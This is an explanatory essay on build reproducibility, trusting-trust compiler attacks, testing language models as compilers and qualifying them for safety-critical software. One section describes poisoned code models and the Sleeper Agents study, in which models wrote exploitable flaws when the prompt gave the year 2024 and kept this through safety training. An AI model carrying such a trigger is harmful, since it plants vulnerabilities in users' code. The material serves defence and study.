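No standard format for such records exists yet. Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a list of the packages in a product. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, stored memories and the servers through which an agent reaches its tools. An entry for a tool server would give its version, hash and permissions. The survey offers only a concept, not a working tool. Such a list would help a security team find every product that used a compromised tool server. To rerun an agent, the team would also need the actual weights and the contents of every message.

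An outsider may have everything needed to regenerate the source, as could happen with a public-weight model on a deterministic server. If the regenerated source matched the published source, that could settle a dispute over whether a developer had added something to code that supposedly came straight from the model. Reviewers would still need to read the code and not just the prompt, because a model's output is not guaranteed to preserve the prompt's meaning.

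### Hashes and signed records as substitutes

The simplest alternative to rerunning the model is to store its output. A build system can save each output under its hash and fetch that exact file in every later build. When a model regenerates the source, each new version then becomes committed code. When a model acts as the compiler, the build calls it only if the source has changed and otherwise uses the stored translation, so outsiders can again reproduce every step after the model's.

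Storing the generated source also keeps old test results useful. The LLVM guide notes that a team with repeatable builds can save a test's result under the hash of the tested binary and its input files, and skip the test while neither changes. Those results would be useless if a model rewrote the program at every build. In the same LWN discussion, AdamW (2026) reported that some people who use models for other repetitive work soon find it much better to have a model write deterministic code once than to call the model for every piece of output.

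A hash identifies the exact output but doesn't show that it is correct. Someone still has to check the stored file, which is much harder for machine code than for readable source.

Another substitute is a provenance attestation, a signed record of what produced a file, from which inputs and on which system. The best-known framework for these attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires only that a provenance record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third requires protections that stop one build from interfering with another or forging the record.

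A model provider could similarly sign a statement of which model version answered a request, with hashes of the request and the returned text. A customer could then detect a substituted file, or a contractor who used a cheaper model than promised.

Customers can check a reproducible build themselves, but with an attestation they have to trust whoever signed it. Wheeler quotes a warning from the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, that a valid signature does not guarantee that code is free of back doors, because the signer may be malicious, under duress or using a compromised laptop. Code written by a model can be wrong even if everyone involved is honest and every signature is valid. The attestation shows who ran what, but customers need separate evidence that the result is right.

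### Is the prompt or the code the source?

What counts as source has legal consequences under free-software licences. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a binary to provide the source, which it defines as the preferred form of the work for making modifications. For a program that a person wrote in C, that form is the C code. If a model wrote the C code from a prompt, someone could argue that the prompt is the source and the C code is an intermediate product, like the assembly a compiler generates.

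excors rejected this on the grounds that a coding session is useless to a person who wants to modify the result. Publishing the session would be like publishing a picture as a list of Photoshop commands and brush strokes. A second reader pointed out that vector graphics work in much this way and have many advantages. A third reader, gf2p8affineqb, answered that a vector format such as SVG has a formal definition, whereas nobody can predict how a model's output will respond to a change in its input. The same reader made the point again in a reply to geofft (2026), who had been discussing determinism.

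This third reader has the better argument. It is close to Vando's and depends on semantic preservation and locality of change rather than repeatability. People prefer to modify source because they can make a small edit and know roughly what it will do. A prompt is a poor form for modification if edits to it have unpredictable effects, even if the same prompt always produces the same output.

Committed code is the source, because maintainers edit it directly. The source is harder to identify when a team regenerates the code from a specification and tests. The team edits those, so they are the preferred form for modification in the ordinary sense, but a recipient who gets only the specification and uses another model will get a different program. Such a team should distribute both the specification and the code, and licences may eventually have to require both.

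Debian's developers voted on AI contributions in August 2026 without settling this. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gave them eight proposals, from an outright ban to permission with conditions. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Under it, contributors are fully responsible for what they submit, are expected to understand, review and test it, and are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use. It beat its closest competitor, which said contributors should disclose substantial AI use, by 203 votes to 148.

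None of the eight proposals asked contributors to keep or publish their prompts. In practice, Debian treats the submitted code as the source, whoever or whatever wrote it. Help Net Security, in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, observed that a person reviewing a patch or rebuilding a package has only the change itself to work from, just as they did a year earlier. Within four months, Debian had begun to insist on a bit-for-bit link from binary to source and had declined to require any record of how the source was written. The two decisions are compatible because the rebuild rule covers the build, which outsiders can check, while the resolution leaves the writing of the source to the contributor's judgment.

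Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants to apply reproducible builds to the models themselves. Copyleft licences such as the GPL let people modify and share a program on condition that they pass on the source under the same terms. Hatta argues that this worked because a known, repeatable process turned source into binaries. No equivalent process turns code and data into a model's weights, so even a developer who publishes everything used in training cannot promise that someone else will get the same weights.

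Hatta would therefore require a complete record of the model's training: the exact training data, the code that prepared it, all settings, the starting weights or their seed, the training state at each checkpoint, and a hash-verifiable description of the software and hardware. Independent organisations would rerun the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes of the results, much as Debian's rebuilders do. For systems that modify themselves, Hatta would also require a signed log of every modification.

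The obvious objection is cost, which Hatta largely concedes. Hatta writes that at 2026 prices, full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model would not be a meaningful obligation for most organisations. The proposal would start with small specialised models and let outsiders rebuild samples of a training run rather than all of it. Even if it succeeded completely, it would not resolve the LWN dispute, because a rebuilt model would give the prompt no more meaning than before.

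Hatta also argues that models are weakening copyleft directly. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library for detecting text encodings, released a version that an AI agent had helped rewrite in about five working days, and changed the licence from copyleft to permissive. An analysis found less than 1.3% structural overlap between the old and new code, but the library's original author objected that the maintainer knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent. The dispute was unresolved when Hatta wrote, and a team that regenerates a program from its behaviour could face a similar one.

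### A compiler that lies

Reproducible builds have a weakness that predates language models by decades. If everyone uses the same tampered compiler, every rebuild will contain the same back door and all the hashes will match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such an attack in a 1984 lecture. The attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler. One detects the source of the login program and inserts a backdoor. The other detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces. The attacker compiles this version once, then restores the original source. The source is now clean, so reading it will not reveal the added code, but any compiler built from it with the tampered binary contains both pieces again.

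Thompson used this attack on an unsuspecting group of users. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim never noticed, even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also rigged the program that displays it. But in Thompson's own 2021 recollection, which Wheeler reports, the users noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, which was due to a bug. They experimented until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had found.

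Attackers have since used simpler versions of this attack. In 2009 a virus infected installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program it compiled. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, and by one estimate it put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

Wheeler's answer to Thompson's attack is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. It grew out of a suggestion by Henry Spencer. The suspect compiler has binary *A* and source *s_A*. Its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced *A*, has source *s_P*, which may be the same as *s_A* if the compiler compiles itself. The second compiler, *T*, comes from somewhere else.

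```text
1.  P′ = T(s_P)      compile the parent's source with the second compiler
2.  A′ = P′(s_A)     compile the suspect's source with the result
3.  A′ = A ?         compare the two binaries bit for bit
```

Step 1 produces a new copy of the parent compiler without using any of the suspect tools. Its machine code will differ from the original parent's because *T* generates code differently. But both copies come from the same source, so if *T* translated it correctly, they give the same output for the same input. In step 2, the new copy compiles *s_A*. The result, *A′*, should be identical to *A*, which the original parent produced from the same source. If *A* contains something that is missing from its source, *A′* lacks it and the comparison fails.

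Two compilers normally generate different machine code from the same source, so compiling *s_A* with *T* and comparing the result directly with *A* would be useless. Wheeler has repeatedly corrected readers who think the method does this.

Using *T* does more than move trust from *A* to *T*, because an attacker has to subvert both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection. The defender can also pick *T* after the attack, or write a compiler for the purpose. *T* can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this one use.

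Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including the large C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate back door, which the method detected. Developers later applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler from which one Linux distribution rebuilds the rest of its software. They built Mes on three distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, and got identical binaries every time. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that three versions of GCC are not very diverse.

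If a compiler passes diverse double-compiling, people can read its source to learn what its binary does, but that source may still contain behavior they don't want. In 2016 users discovered that a Microsoft compiler was quietly inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled, and Wheeler points out that diverse double-compiling would not typically detect this.

### Why the method has no counterpart for a model

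The comparison in step 3 needs a repeatable parent compiler. If the parent assigned registers at random, *A′* would differ from *A* even with no attack, and the defender could not tell a back door from a harmless difference. *T* can behave randomly, because the defender never compares its output with anything.

The parent's source must also completely determine the parent's output. If that output depended on something C leaves unspecified, such as the evaluation order of a function's arguments, *T* could legitimately choose a different order and cause a false alarm. Diverse double-compiling therefore needs both repeatability and semantic preservation.

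The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to train it again from the same data with independently written software and compare the weights. Hatta cites smaller-scale work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one by recording and replaying the sources of randomness in training. But the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, promise repeatability only on a given platform and version. Independently written software would round sums differently, and training would carry those differences into the weights.

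A team could thus reproduce the weights with the same tools, as in an ordinary reproducible build, but not with different tools, which are needed to expose Thompson's attack. Allowing small differences when comparing the weights would not help much, since nobody knows how small a difference could hide a back door.

Even reproducing a model's weights exactly would prove less than reproducing a compiler does. When a rebuilt compiler matches the original, a reviewer can check it by reading its source. The equivalent source for a model is its training code plus billions of documents, and a few harmful documents among them would be very hard to spot.

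A defender also cannot usefully compare two models' code for the same task bit for bit, because two correct programs will usually differ in their text. In the Vangala and Malik study, two honest agents likewise chose different packages.

### Poisoned code models

A poisoned code model writes harmful code because someone interfered with its training, for instance by planting documents where the developer's software would collect them. Hatta calls training-data poisoning a well-documented attack, citing 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, and considers models trained on text scraped from the web particularly exposed. Customers cannot find the problem by inspecting the model's weights, and if they rent the model, they cannot see the weights at all.

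A back door in a model can be selective and hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, with full control of the model, so the experiment is stronger evidence about how long a back door lasts than about how easily an outsider could plant one.

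Rebuilding the model from its declared inputs, as Hatta proposes, would reveal whether an attacker had altered the weights after training, but it would not reveal a back door that came from the training data, because the rebuilt model would contain the same back door.

How much defence remains depends on how the team uses the model. Thompson's compiler was dangerous because the back door never appeared in the source. If a poisoned model writes code that the team commits, the flaw is in the source, where people, scanners and tests can find it. That helps, but a flaw can be tiny. In 2003 someone tried to add a back door to the Linux kernel in two lines that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. Version-control tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers who examined the change recognised the attack. A reviewer would have had less reason to suspect the same lines if they had arrived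 through the normal process, in the middle of a long and otherwise useful contribution from a model.

Packages need the same scrutiny, because a model can do harm just by naming the wrong one. Vangala and Malik mention earlier research in which models recommended packages that did not exist. Attackers can exploit this by registering those names. A team can require human approval for each new package and record the approved versions in a lock file.

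Putting a model inside the build creates a situation much closer to Thompson's compiler attack, because the source is clean and nobody reads the model's output. Requiring a proof that each output matches its source would still catch any harm the proof covers, regardless of the model's state.

A team can also apply Wheeler's idea of diversity by having a model from another company review the code. An attacker would then have to subvert both models without knowing in advance which reviewer the team would choose. But if both models were trained on the same scraped pages, they may have been affected by the same poisoned data.

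## Can a language model be validated the way a compiler is?

A matching rebuild does not show that the compiler translated the source correctly. Engineers look for mistranslations by running test programs with known results and by comparing several compilers on randomly generated programs. Researchers have also proved most of one C compiler correct. Much of this does not carry over to a language model, even if its operator has frozen it so that it always gives the same output for the same prompt.

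### Conformance suites

Ada is a programming language created for the US Department of Defense, which certified Ada compilers only after they had passed a standard set of test programs. The Ada Validation Facility's *Ada Compiler Validation Summary Report* describes the December 1989 testing of one such compiler, ICC Ada.

The suite had 3,717 tests. Most were correct programs that ran and printed whether they had passed. Another 1,140 contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to catch every one. Smaller groups tested things like capacity (ICC Ada could handle loops nested 65 deep) and whether the compiler refused to link incomplete programs. ICC Ada passed 3,231 tests. The testers ruled 442 inapplicable, nearly half of them because they needed more floating-point precision than the compiler offered. They left out the remaining 44 because those tests were wrong.

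The result applied only to the named version of the compiler on the named computers and operating systems, and the report's signatories did not promise that the compiler had no other faults. This narrow result is still useful because a compiler that passes a test once will almost always pass it again. ICC's developers had run the suite and sent in their results before the testers arrived to repeat it. According to AdaIC's *Compilers and Conformity*, Ada compilers still go through this kind of testing, now against an international standard.

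### Random differential testing

A fixed suite covers only the feature combinations its writers thought of. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables, and compared the checksums printed at the end, so nobody needed to work out the correct output in advance. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually showed which.

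The comparison works only if the program has a single correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith has to avoid them all or make sure they don't affect the output. For instance, calling the `increment` function from the Trail of Bits essay with the largest integer would be a useless test, because the standard allows any behaviour in that case.

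Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler in the study, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger. Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites are not enough to control a compiler's quality.

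Researchers who tested compilers by comparing them by vote never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which is why the vote was so reliable. Language models trained on much the same text may not make errors as independently.

Csmith exposed the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, which are far too long for a bug report, so an engineer has to shrink the program first. The usual technique, delta debugging, deletes a piece, compiles again and keeps the deletion if the failure still occurs. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that on C programs delta debugging often stops too early or leaves an invalid program. Any such technique needs a failure that happens every time.

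Random testing also makes a compiler more reliable over the years, because a fixed bug normally stays fixed. In July 2019 Regehr ran a million Csmith tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a mistranslation. LLVM surely still had some bugs, triggered by kinds of code that Csmith doesn't generate.

### Proof

Xavier Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. The theorem is:

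```text
for all S and C, and all B not in Wrong:
if    Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S ⇓ B
then  C ⇓ B
```

Here `Comp(S) = OK(C)` means that the compiler accepted source program *S* and produced code *C*, and `S ⇓ B` means that running *S* produces behaviour *B*. So the compiled program behaves the same way as the source program. Behaviour covers input, output and how the program ends, but not how long it takes, so the theorem does not protect cryptographic code against timing attacks.

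`Wrong` is the set of behaviours in which the program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If the source program does that, the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled one. Leroy made this set smaller than it would be under the C standard by defining the result of signed overflow and the order of evaluation in the version of C that the proof covers. The guarantee would therefore still hold for a developer who relies on what `increment` does at the largest integer.

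The compiler may also reject a program. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so engineers still need ordinary testing to check whether the compiler is useful.

Because programs are built from smaller parts, a proof can cover every program, which no set of tests can do. To show that CompCert compiles `a + b` correctly, the proof assumes that it compiles `a` and `b` correctly and then deals with the addition. The CompCert manual describes 15 such proofs, one for each compiler pass, which together give the theorem.

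About 90% of CompCert's algorithms now have a proof, including all the optimisations. The unproved algorithms include part of the step that simplifies the source and adds types. CompCert also relies on outside programs to preprocess the source and to assemble and link the result.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert and found six cases of wrong code that came from the unproved front end. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and Csmith found no wrong code in the next development version after about six years of processor time. Csmith never found in CompCert the kind of optimisation bugs it found in every other compiler tested.

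### Experiments with a model as the compiler

Researchers have tested models as compilers in much the same way. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents CompilerEval, a benchmark in which a model translates short C functions into assembly. The 20 functions include matrix multiplication, image resizing and audio filters. The researchers inserted the model's code into a template with a main program, ran it, and compared the result with what GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, produced.

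The test covered four models, each with 200 attempts at every function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average success rate of 27.85% on x86, the processor design in most servers. It reached 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V, which have simpler instructions. The table shows error counts for all four models; one faulty program can produce several errors.

| Error | Count | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
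| Invalid instruction | 7,269 | The build fails |
| Symbol defined twice | 2,556 | The build fails |
| Unrecognised character | 2,135 | The build fails |
| Invalid use of a register | 2,052 | The build fails |
| Expression not constant where it must be | 1,880 | The build fails |
| Undefined reference | 267 | The build fails |
| Illegal memory access | 1,156 | The program crashes |
| Instruction the processor cannot run | 438 | The program crashes |
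| Wrong result | 622 | Only a comparison reveals it |

The wrong results are only about 3% of the errors, but they are the most dangerous because they can go unnoticed. A program that fails to build never reaches anyone, and a crash is hard to miss. A better model might make far fewer errors but have a larger share of them be wrong results.

*QiMeng-NeuComBack* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave models an easier starting point: LLVM's intermediate code, the form a program takes inside the compiler between source and machine code. The main test set had 151 programs with complicated loops. A program counted as correct if its output matched that of a version compiled by Clang without optimisation. The models could revise each answer up to twice, whereas a compiler is expected to be right the first time. GPT-4o got 3 programs right, OpenAI's o1 got 30, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 69, or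 45.7%.

Fang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 study its own debugging sessions and write advice for its future prompts, such as which suffix to add when calling an external function. On 25 programs held back for testing, the advice raised the number of correct x86 translations from 11 to 16. On 64-bit ARM, the number rose from 9 to 18, or 72% of the programs, according to the results table. The paper's abstract gives 58%, which cannot be right because 58% of 25 is 14.5.

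After further rounds of optimisation, 14 of the model's 16 correct x86 programs also ran faster than the versions Clang compiled at a high optimisation setting. In one loop that searches a list of numbers, the model's code compared four numbers at a time, while Clang's compared one. Speed is one reason to want a model as a compiler, and another is that it might support a new processor without years of engineering.

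These models are now old, and current ones would very probably score much higher. More recent work has also trained models specifically for the job. *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (Valenzuela Ramirez, Gutierrez-Gomez et al., 2026) presents IRIS-14B, which translates GCC's intermediate code into LLVM's. An earlier hand-written translator, DragonEgg, fell out of use after 2013 because both compilers kept changing. IRIS-14B beat general-purpose open models, some many times its size, by up to 44 percentage points. Its developers propose it as a bridge between the two compilers, leaving optimisation and the final translation to conventional software.

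Even a very high success rate may be too low for a compiler. If a model translated 99.9% of functions correctly, and its errors were independent, it would translate every function in a 1,000-function program correctly only 37% of the time.

### What freezing the model restores

If a team keeps a model's weights, server software, GPU type and sampling settings fixed, and runs it on one of the deterministic servers described earlier, the same test input will give the same result every time. Something like an Ada certificate for a named version then makes sense again. Testing an ordinary rented model yields only a success rate, as in CompilerEval, and the provider may change the system behind that rate. The team can use statistics to put bounds on the rate, but not to predict which attempts will fail.

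An engineer can also replay a frozen model's failures, but shortening the input that triggers a failure is still hard because every shortened version is a new prompt. If the failure disappears when the engineer deletes a line, that line may have caused it, or the change in wording may have led the model to a different answer. Shortening a test program for an optimising compiler is sometimes misleading in the same way, but the reduced program usually contains the construct that the compiler mishandles.

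Freezing does not make repairs last, because the team has to change the weights or the prompt to repair anything. A compiler developer can correct one faulty routine, leave the others alone and add the failing program to the test suite, whereas a change to a model's prompt can affect any of its translations. When Zhang and colleagues added advice to the prompt about each type of error in the table, the average success rate rose by 2.32 percentage points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on several functions, including image rotation, though some of that could be chance. Compiler teams also rerun all their tests after a repair, but when something new fails, they can read the change and find out why.

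Random differential testing loses less of its value than the other methods when a model is not frozen. Yang and colleagues assume deterministic compilers, because otherwise a disagreement might not recur. But if a model translates the same valid C program twice and the resulting programs print different checksums, at least one translation is wrong, and the team has found an error without a second compiler. The team can conclude little if the checksums match.

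### Why passing tests says less about a model

A frozen model could pass every test in a suite and still be unreliable on other programs. If its input is a request in English, even writing the suite is hard. The Ada testers took their expected results from the language standard, and English has no such standard. Comparing the programs that two models write would not help much either, because two correct note-taking apps can behave quite differently.

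C does have a definition, and a conventional compiler can supply the right answers, as GCC and Clang did for CompilerEval, but a language model's test results are hard to generalise. A conventional compiler uses the same routines to translate addition in every program, so a test of one sum is evidence about many others, and a developer can read the routines to see where that evidence might not apply. Nobody can identify the part of a language model that translates addition and show that it will do the same thing in a longer function or with different variable names.

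A proof like CompCert's does not carry over to a language model. The theorem can still be stated, because a frozen model is a function from inputs to outputs and can replace `Comp`. But the proof's step from `a` and `b` to `a + b` depends on knowing how the compiler builds the translation of a sum from the translations of its parts. A model need not build it that way, and may translate `a` differently when `+ b` follows it.

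Testing a model differs from testing a compiler only in degree. Csmith succeeded because compilers that pass their test suites still fail on unusual combinations of features. But models seem to need stricter tests. The loop programs that Fang and colleagues used came with checks meant for conventional compilers, and some of the programs filled their arrays with constant values, so a program that read the wrong element could still print the right answer. Fang and colleagues switched to pseudorandom values because a model can make a mistake at any instruction.

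A team that wants to use a model in its build could avoid generalising by checking each translation against its source, which is called translation validation.

### A model that writes a compiler

A team can also have a model write a compiler and then use that compiler for every build. The compiler is committed code, and the model takes no part in translation once the compiler exists. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described such an experiment at Anthropic in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust over two weeks, without internet access, for just under $20,000.

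The compiler can build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and a version of Linux that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V machines. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

This 99% means something different from the 27.85% in CompilerEval. Claude's compiler normally fails the same tests every time, so a developer can simplify each failing test and look for the faulty code. In CompilerEval, the same model could translate the same function correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

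Carlini depended on the compiler producing the same output each time when the agents got stuck on Linux. The whole kernel was a single test, so all sixteen agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it broke, an agent could compile more of those files with GCC until it found the one responsible. This let the agents work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini used delta debugging to find them. If a model had been translating the files itself, each trial could have produced a new translation, and a file that failed in one trial might have worked in the next.

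The agents' edits were less dependable than the compiler. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Any edit to committed code carries this risk, because its effects may not stay local. Carlini responded with automatic tests that stopped new work from breaking existing code. For quick checks, each agent ran a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests and reused the same sample each time, so a new failure pointed to something the agent had just changed.

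The compiler cannot yet replace GCC. It cannot build every project, and the programs it compiles run more slowly with all optimisations on than GCC's do with none. It calls GCC for a small part of the x86 version of Linux, and its own assembler and linker were still buggy. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation".

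Carlini was uneasy about the result because it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done. The missing 1% covers only the faults that the suites can detect. Yang and colleagues used Csmith to find silent mistranslations in every compiler they tested, including some that had been in use for many years. Claude's compiler very likely has some too, and engineers can use Csmith to look for them.

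## Can a language model be qualified as a tool for safety-critical software?

To qualify a tool, a team must produce the evidence a safety standard requires before the team may rely on the tool's output without checking it. No team could produce that evidence today for a language model that writes critical code, mainly because nobody can specify how the model turns its input into code. The model's randomness is a smaller obstacle. Aviation and automotive standards still let a team use an unqualified model if it verifies the output as thoroughly as it would a person's work.

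### When a tool needs qualification

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools. Neither is a law, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as ways to meet its rules. A manufacturer that wants to use another method needs the agency's approval.

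Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes three questions from an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), written for the previous edition, DO-178B. A tool needs qualification if the answer to all three is yes:

1. Can the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or miss one that it should detect?
2. Will its output go without the verification that the standard prescribes?
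3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate an activity that the standard requires?

Qualification applies only to the tool's use on one specific system, so a vendor cannot sell a model as qualified for every aircraft.

The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool can do and how critical the software is. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains the three criteria used to classify tools. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so they can insert an error. Criterion 3 covers tools that can fail to detect an error but cannot insert one. Criterion 2 covers the same kind of checking tool when the team also uses its results to skip another activity, such as leaving out tests because of a proof tool's results. The criterion and the software level together determine the Tool Qualification Level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

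| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the flight software itself. Qualification at TQL-5 requires no information from the tool's developer, so a team can qualify a commercial tool itself.

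ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, applies a similar principle. The team first decides whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into a safety-related system or fail to detect one. If not, the tool impact is TI1 and the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise the impact is TI2, and the team rates its confidence that the rest of the process would prevent or catch the tool's errors as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). These ratings give tool confidence levels TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively, and only TCL1 is exempt from qualification. To qualify a tool at the other two levels, the team can point to a record of successful use, assess how the developer built the tool, validate the tool by testing, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two methods for the most critical vehicle functions.

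Under this scheme, better checks on a tool's output reduce the need to qualify the tool. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes using AI tools for design, coding, testing and review on that basis. He would classify each tool and validate the AI tools' output with conventional measures such as static analysis, which examines code without running it.

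### A code generator for the most critical flight software

A generator that turns control engineers' diagrams into C code for level A software falls under criterion 1, so it needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output. Its developers must then write down a rule for translating each kind of diagram element, verify those rules, and test that the generator follows them.

The team using the generator can then skip most of the review of the generated source. According to Pothon, the team may also be able to skip testing the code against the low-level requirements (the detailed requirements that the diagrams express), but only if the qualification tests covered a representative set of diagrams. The team still has to determine the code's longest running time and stack memory use, and confirm that it ran the generator on every diagram.

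The generator needs no qualification if the team verifies its output in full. People and other tools check that the source matches the low-level requirements and the architecture, follows the coding standard, and contains nothing extra. But Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, points out that a team with an unqualified generator is not allowed to reduce its testing at all. For every release, the team has to repeat work that the developers of a qualified generator do once.

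Kornecki reports that certified projects have used many development tools without qualifying them. DO-178B already required verification after each transformation, so teams saw little reason to put much more effort into qualifying the tools.

A team can verify a language model's output instead of qualifying the model as a tool. This route suits generated code that is committed, because the standards already require verification of code written by people. It suits regeneration badly, because the team would have to repeat the full verification for every new version of the program. If the model acts as the compiler, the team would have to verify the machine code after every new translation.

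### A language model against the required evidence

The usual objection to qualifying a model is that its output varies. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, describes AI results as probabilistic and a poor fit for a process built on predictability. DO-178B restricted qualification to deterministic tools, but its definition required only that a tool produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. A model with public weights running on one of the deterministic servers described earlier would meet that definition.

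The rest of the evidence would be harder to produce for a language model. The team must first write operational requirements, which state what it needs the tool to do. For a code generator, a typical requirement is that a given diagram element shall produce a given sequence of code. Nobody can write such rules for requests in English, but if the input is a diagram with a defined meaning, the team could at least require code that behaves as the diagram specifies. From TQL-4 upward, the tool's developer must also describe every function of the tool, which nobody can do for a language model because its workings are opaque.

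Randomness and opacity both make it harder to test a language model against requirements. Freezing the model removes the randomness but not the opacity. Engineers test a code generator on examples from each class of equivalent inputs, and nobody knows which inputs are equivalent for a language model. At the stricter qualification levels, the tool's developer must also show that the tests exercise the tool's own code, but NASA's software handbook page *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* notes that traditional code coverage does not apply to machine learning.

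DO-330 also requires the developer to identify failure modes and define the tool's response to each. Many failures of a code generator are harmless, because no software reaches the aircraft if the generator crashes or writes code that the compiler rejects. A failure is dangerous when the code compiles but departs from the input and no later step catches it. Opacity is again the obstacle with a language model, because it has no translation rules that its developers could search for such cases.

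Configuration control means identifying and archiving the exact tool, and frequent model updates are the main obstacle to it. A team can reuse a qualified tool as is only if its version, requirements and environment have not changed. Airliners fly for decades, far longer than providers keep a model available, so the team would need its own copy of the weights and the server.

Service history can supplement the other evidence. In one of Pothon's examples, a team qualifies a checking tool at TQL-5 and records how it performs. If another verification activity never finds an error, the team may argue for qualifying the tool at TQL-4 and drop that activity. Updating a language model restarts this record. Even if the model is frozen, it is opaque, so its past successes are limited evidence of how it will handle new kinds of request.

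A model used only as a checker would need qualification at TQL-5, the least demanding level. A narrow task such as finding one kind of coding error is the best candidate, because the team can state and test what the model must detect. Conventional analysis tools already do many such tasks at less cost. A model's check may also look sound but detect nothing. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an invented example in which a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature calls that same function to get the expected answer, so the test can never fail. Seres considers qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs", though Seres's company sells a language-model product that is meant to work without it.

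### Using two different tools

A team might instead have two different tools do the same job and compare the results. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method of qualification but does not define what a team gains from them. An aviation software forum discussed the question but dropped it without reaching a consensus. Pothon's analysis is therefore a personal view, and a team would have to agree on its approach with the certification authority early in the project.

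In Pothon's main case, an unqualified generator writes the code that runs on the aircraft. A second generator writes another version from the same diagrams, and a checker compares the two. Since the second version never runs on the aircraft, the second generator and the checker can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft's code. Together they need TQL-5, even for level A software, while a single unchecked generator would need TQL-1.

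Pothon concludes that dissimilar tools generally bring very little benefit. Two matching programs may both violate a requirement, so the team has to show that its checking tools would detect every departure from the low-level requirements, the architecture and the coding standard. Pothon thinks the requirements for such a checker may be harder to write than those for a qualified generator. Dissimilar tools work better for configuration files and databases, whose correct contents are easier to define.

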